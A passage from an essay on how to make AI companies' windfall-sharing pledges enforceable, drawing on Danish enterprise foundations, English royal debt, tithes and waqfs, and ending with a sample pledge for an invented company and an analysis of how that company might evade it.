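Losing in court must also cost the company more than it saved by refusing to pay. In the earlier example of a $500 billion debt and a court with a 90% chance of enforcing it, a surcharge of just over 11% would make refusal unprofitable. If the company's lawyers and lobbyists cut the chance of enforcement to 50%, the court would have to award more than double the debt to have the same effect.

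Contracts are a poor place for such surcharges. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* explains that English courts strike out a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest.

Delaware recently made an exception for mergers. In *Crispo v. Musk*, a case about the purchase of Twitter, its Court of Chancery held that a company could not enforce a clause entitling it to the premium its shareholders would have received if the buyer had not walked away. *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A* reports that the state changed its corporate law to make such clauses enforceable from August 2024. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) says the new provision lets merger agreements include penalties that ordinary contract law forbids. The provision does not help enforce a windfall pledge, but it shows that a legislature can remove the obstacle.

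Parliament let tithe owners claim triple damages. A statute could impose a similar penalty on an AI company without the company's agreement. Alternatively, an independent custodian could hold some of the company's shares as security from the start and hand them over if a payment is late, much as a landlord keeps a deposit.

Even an honest court and a determined charity may be of little use if the government turns against the pledge. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes a hypothetical government that would rather tax or nationalise a company with a windfall than let it give the money away. The government presses the competition regulator to declare the pledges illegal. The company then accepts a fine in a deal that permanently frees it from its promise, which may be the cheapest outcome for its shareholders.

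### Accounts that strangers can check

Shares are a good base for a pledge because a register shows who owns them. Profit is a worse base, but outsiders can audit it if the pledge gives them access to the books and someone other than the company chooses the auditor. Pakistan's savings deduction is the best evidence for using a recorded base, though it also shows the weakness of doing so, since some savers moved their money to exempt accounts.

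Publishing where the money went is a separate safeguard that takes little work. Lauritzen Fonden's *Grants 2024 (mio. DKK)* fits on a single page. The foundation, which owns a Danish shipping group, made a profit of 600 million kroner and approved 69.4 million in grants. More than half went to social work, 2 million to the group's employees and 0.4 million to relatives of the Lauritzen family. Readers can work out that grants came to about 12% of the year's profit and 0.7% of the foundation's net assets. Anyone who thinks that is too little can cite specific figures, whereas Latter-day Saints had no such page to consult.

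Danish law requires foundations that own businesses to have an outside audit and file annual reports, which the authority publishes and spot-checks. But these foundations can keep details of their grants private in some circumstances, and foundations without a business need to submit accounts only when the authority asks. In June 2025, a government-appointed committee recommended more openness for foundations without a business (Plesner's *Proposal to modernise the Danish Foundations Act and enhance supervision*).

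Publishing information achieves little if nobody can act on it. Carolingian priests had to divide the tithe in front of witnesses, but a villager who saw that the poor had not received their third still needed a bishop willing to act.

### Trustees the donor didn't choose

An outside body can appoint the trustees, and the deed can bar the donor from removing them. Danish law is less strict. It lets the founder and the founder's family sit on the board, but they cannot together hold a majority. It also bars board members from taking part in any deal between themselves and the foundation. A similar rule that also covered directors of the company on the other side of the deal would have kept most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors out of the decision to exchange its claim.

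The Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882, is an extreme case because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its entire board (Hansmann and Thomsen, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, 2018). In a recent year the foundation gave 757 million kroner to basic research, according to its *Annual reports and key figures*. This arrangement suits a foundation meant to support science, but an AI company that wanted to help poor people and let a science academy choose its trustees should expect a lot of the money to go to research.

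Independent trustees can also become unaccountable. Most Danish foundation boards choose their own successors, and if such a board grows lazy, usually no private person can do anything about it.

Rule changes also need an outside check. In Denmark, the foundation authority must approve any change to the charter. The prevailing view among legal scholars is that a foundation's purpose can be changed only if it has become impossible or seriously inappropriate, though others think good reasons should be enough. Under either view, an empty caravan inn would justify a new purpose, but a mutawalli's wish to own a better farm would not. Smaller changes face an easier test. Outside approval can work, as it did with the judges in Trabzon, but it failed elsewhere when judges took bribes.

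### What made English kings better borrowers

North and Weingast studied a ruler who was stronger than any of his creditors. They argue that a ruler can make his promises believable either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting limits that stop him from breaking them. Reputation is the weaker method, because a king who might lose his throne in a war cares little about borrowing on good terms in ten years and takes the money now.

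England's Stuart kings did this repeatedly. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 from London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then made the lenders renew the loan every year. His son repaid them in 1628.

After the revolution of 1688, the king could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented the kind of people who lent to him. Parliament could veto his spending and audit it, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. The arrangement lasted because both sides wanted it to. The king knew that Parliament had removed his predecessor, and Parliament now voted him enough tax to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% by the 1730s.

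The main criticism is that lenders were much less impressed. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. They also found that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. If that is right, an AI company shouldn't expect investors or the public to reward a binding pledge quickly, and the goodwill meant to persuade companies to sign may come late.

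Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues more narrowly that the revolution mattered because Parliament began granting taxes for short periods. Suppose a king has permanent revenue P and other revenue T that Parliament can end in n years. With a yearly discount rate r, the share of his income under threat is T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ/(P + T). If r is 10% and Parliament can end 60 of every 100 pounds, the share is about 55% when it can do so in one year and 28% when it must wait eight. Cox puts the actual share at 7% for James II and 69% for William and Mary.

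Cox argues that this threat made Parliament's audits worth doing. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year before the revolution and had tripled by 1700. The war with France would have pushed taxes up anyway, so the revolution doesn't explain the whole increase, but Parliament certainly had much more control over the king afterward.

William's case is hard to apply to AI companies because he needed new money every year, and a company with a windfall would not need anyone's money. The time to bind the company is while it is still selling shares to pay for data centres, and the constraints have to keep working after the fundraising stops.

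### Danish foundations that own companies

A less distant example is Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. Founders usually handed control to the foundation irrevocably at the end of their careers, and the foundation's directors earn fixed fees regardless of profits.

Economists would expect foundation-owned companies to perform poorly, but Hansmann and Thomsen report that they have been about as profitable as other Danish companies. The comparison is flawed because foreign buyers often take over the most successful of the other companies, which removes them from the figures, and because smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse. Among 110 foundation-owned companies, performance was better where the foundation's governance put its directors in a position more like an owner's,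 with some distance from the company's managers. So separating a foundation's board from the company's need not ruin the company, as an AI firm might fear it would.

These foundations have a good record of giving, but Danish law does not oblige them to give anything to charity. They must use their income for the purpose in their charter, which may be the company itself. For example, the foundation of the paint maker Hempel must first secure the company and then support good causes from its profits.

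Foundations that own businesses still give a great deal. Danish foundations of all kinds donated €2.64 billion in 2019, €402 million more than in 2016, and those that own businesses supplied 90% of the increase (Philea (2021)). By 2022, total spending had reached €4.34 billion, according to Philea's *Country profile*, although about a sixth of that was not for public benefit and included grants to founders' families and to employees. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists 2,206 grants worth 10.9 billion kroner and another 0.9 billion in philanthropic investments, roughly $1.8 billion altogether. Novo Nordisk's profits had grown enormously by then, and they are perhaps the closest thing to a windfall that such a foundation has had to share.

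Much of the money pays for research, and it is unclear how much it redistributes wealth. Denmark is also a rich country with honest officials, and its regulator rarely has to intervene. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case extreme enough for the regulator to replace board members. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) warns that the model needs good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

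Other countries would have to adapt the enterprise foundation model to their own laws. American tax law, for example, has barred private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares since 1969. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* is a ready-made text for legislators, with articles on board independence, transparency and official approval of charter changes.

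### A pledge for an invented company

Suppose Tarnbrook, a listed AI company worth $200 billion, wants to make a pledge that its own future directors could not easily escape. It is based in a country with a foundation authority like Denmark's. The pledge might read:

1. Tarnbrook today gives 5% of its shares irrevocably to the Tarnbrook Trust. If it later issues shares below their market price, it will give the trust enough free shares to make up the loss.
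2. Tarnbrook also issues the trust a special share, which earns 20% of any yearly profit above $200 billion. Profit includes that of every company that Tarnbrook or its controlling owners control.
3. The foundation authority chooses the auditor who certifies the profit. The trust publishes every payment it receives and every grant it makes.
4. A custodian holds another 5% of Tarnbrook's shares as security. If a payment is 90 days late, the custodian gives the trust shares worth 125% of the debt.
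5. A federation of food banks, a network of aid charities and the national ombudsman appoint the trustees. Nobody may serve who has worked for Tarnbrook in the past five years, or work for it in the five years after leaving. Only a court can remove a trustee.
6. The trust spends at least 5% of its assets each year, two-thirds of it on people in the poorer half of the world.
7. Each appointing body may sue Tarnbrook or the trustees, and a fund that Tarnbrook pays for today covers the legal costs.
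8. Tarnbrook gives the trust 60 days' notice before it sells or exclusively licenses any major technology.
9. The authority and a court must both approve any change to this pledge. They may change what the trust pays for. They may let Tarnbrook pay late if it would otherwise fail, but they may not reduce what it owes.

If Tarnbrook earned $1 trillion in a year, it would owe $160 billion on the special share. If it refused to pay, the custodian would hand over shares worth $200 billion. If the company were worth $15 trillion, the security would be worth $750 billion, enough to cover more than three missed payments.

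### Three attempts to escape

Tarnbrook cannot avoid the special share by licensing its best model cheaply to a company that its founder owns, which then earns the trillion, because the pledge counts the profits of companies that the controlling owners control. Selling the model to an unrelated buyer for $150 billion does avoid it, because the price is below the $200 billion threshold. The trust then gains only through its 5% holding.

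The notice period gives the trust two months to ask a court to block the sale. A general duty of good faith would be a weaker defence in England. *England & Wales & Windfalls* notes that the Court of Appeal had considered an express duty of this kind only once in a decade, and read it narrowly. But if Tarnbrook sells in secret to an honest buyer, the trust would probably have only a claim for damages. The pledge could require the custodian to forfeit all its shares after an unannounced sale, though a judge might strike that out as a penalty. This gap would be hard to close without a statute.

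Next, Tarnbrook tries to replace the trustees. It can't appoint or remove them, so it has to influence the people who can. It might give the food banks $100 million and wait for them to nominate friendlier trustees. Three appointing bodies make this slower and more expensive, and published accounts from all three would make it easier to spot. But a company that owed $160 billion a year would still find it worth trying. That is why the trustees' power is limited. Even a friendly board could not cancel the debt, and an appointing body that was still independent could sue.

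Tarnbrook's most dangerous attempt to escape the special share is a polite offer to replace it. Before any windfall, the company tells the trustees that the special share is scaring off investors and offers them another 5% of the company in exchange, worth $10 billion today. Suppose that after a windfall the special share would pay $160 billion a year forever, starting ten years from now. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments would be worth about $679 billion today if they were certain. If the chance of a windfall is 1%, the special share is worth $6.8 billion and the trustees should accept, but if the chance is 2%, it is worth $13.6 billion and they should refuse. No judge can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, and the company knows far more about its prospects than the trustees do.

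The last clause deals with this by forbidding the exchange. Outsiders can redirect the money when its purpose becomes outdated, but nobody can trade away the amount. OpenAI's nonprofit and the waqfs did not separate these two kinds of change. The clause also rules out some sensible trades, and a company that needed to drop the special share to survive could only postpone its payments. Investors would know this from the start and pay less for Tarnbrook's shares.

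A legislature could still override every clause, as Egypt's government did with its waqfs. No private document can prevent that.

### How far the comparison holds

Religious givers feared God and their neighbours. A company can't fear God, though some of its staff may care a great deal about giving. Private zakat's long survival without collectors is therefore poor evidence that companies will pay when nobody makes them. Evasion by religious givers is better evidence of how companies will behave, because if believers handed officials damp rice and thin sheaves, firms with expensive tax lawyers are unlikely to be more scrupulous.

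Harvests were easier to see than profits, which an AI company can move between countries and years. Shares in a listed company are easier to count than either, which strengthens the case for pledging shares rather than only a percentage of profit.

The difference in timing matters more. Zakat and tithes came due every year, so officials gained practice, courts set precedents and each side learned what the other would do. A windfall may come only once, to one company, with no precedent. The small early payments that O'Keefe and colleagues recommend would provide some practice, but only with much smaller sums.

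English courts could make a farmer pay because he was weak. An AI company with a windfall would be more like the monasteries and sultans, who were strong enough to keep what they were supposed to pass on, so triple damages would probably work less well against it than they did against farmers. The waqf is the closest match because its founder was rich, gave property once and often tried to keep some of the benefit.

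The lessons that carry over best don't depend on faith, yearly repetition or a weak payer. Property that has already changed hands is safer than a promise. Money tends to end up elsewhere when nobody can represent its intended recipients in court, and a donor who chooses the trustees usually keeps some of what he gave. These lessons held for both Muslim officials and English monasteries, which had little in common apart from wealth and power, and they fit what has happened at OpenAI so far. Evidence from religious levies on harvests can't settle how large a penalty would have to be, or whether any court could collect $160 billion from an unwilling company.
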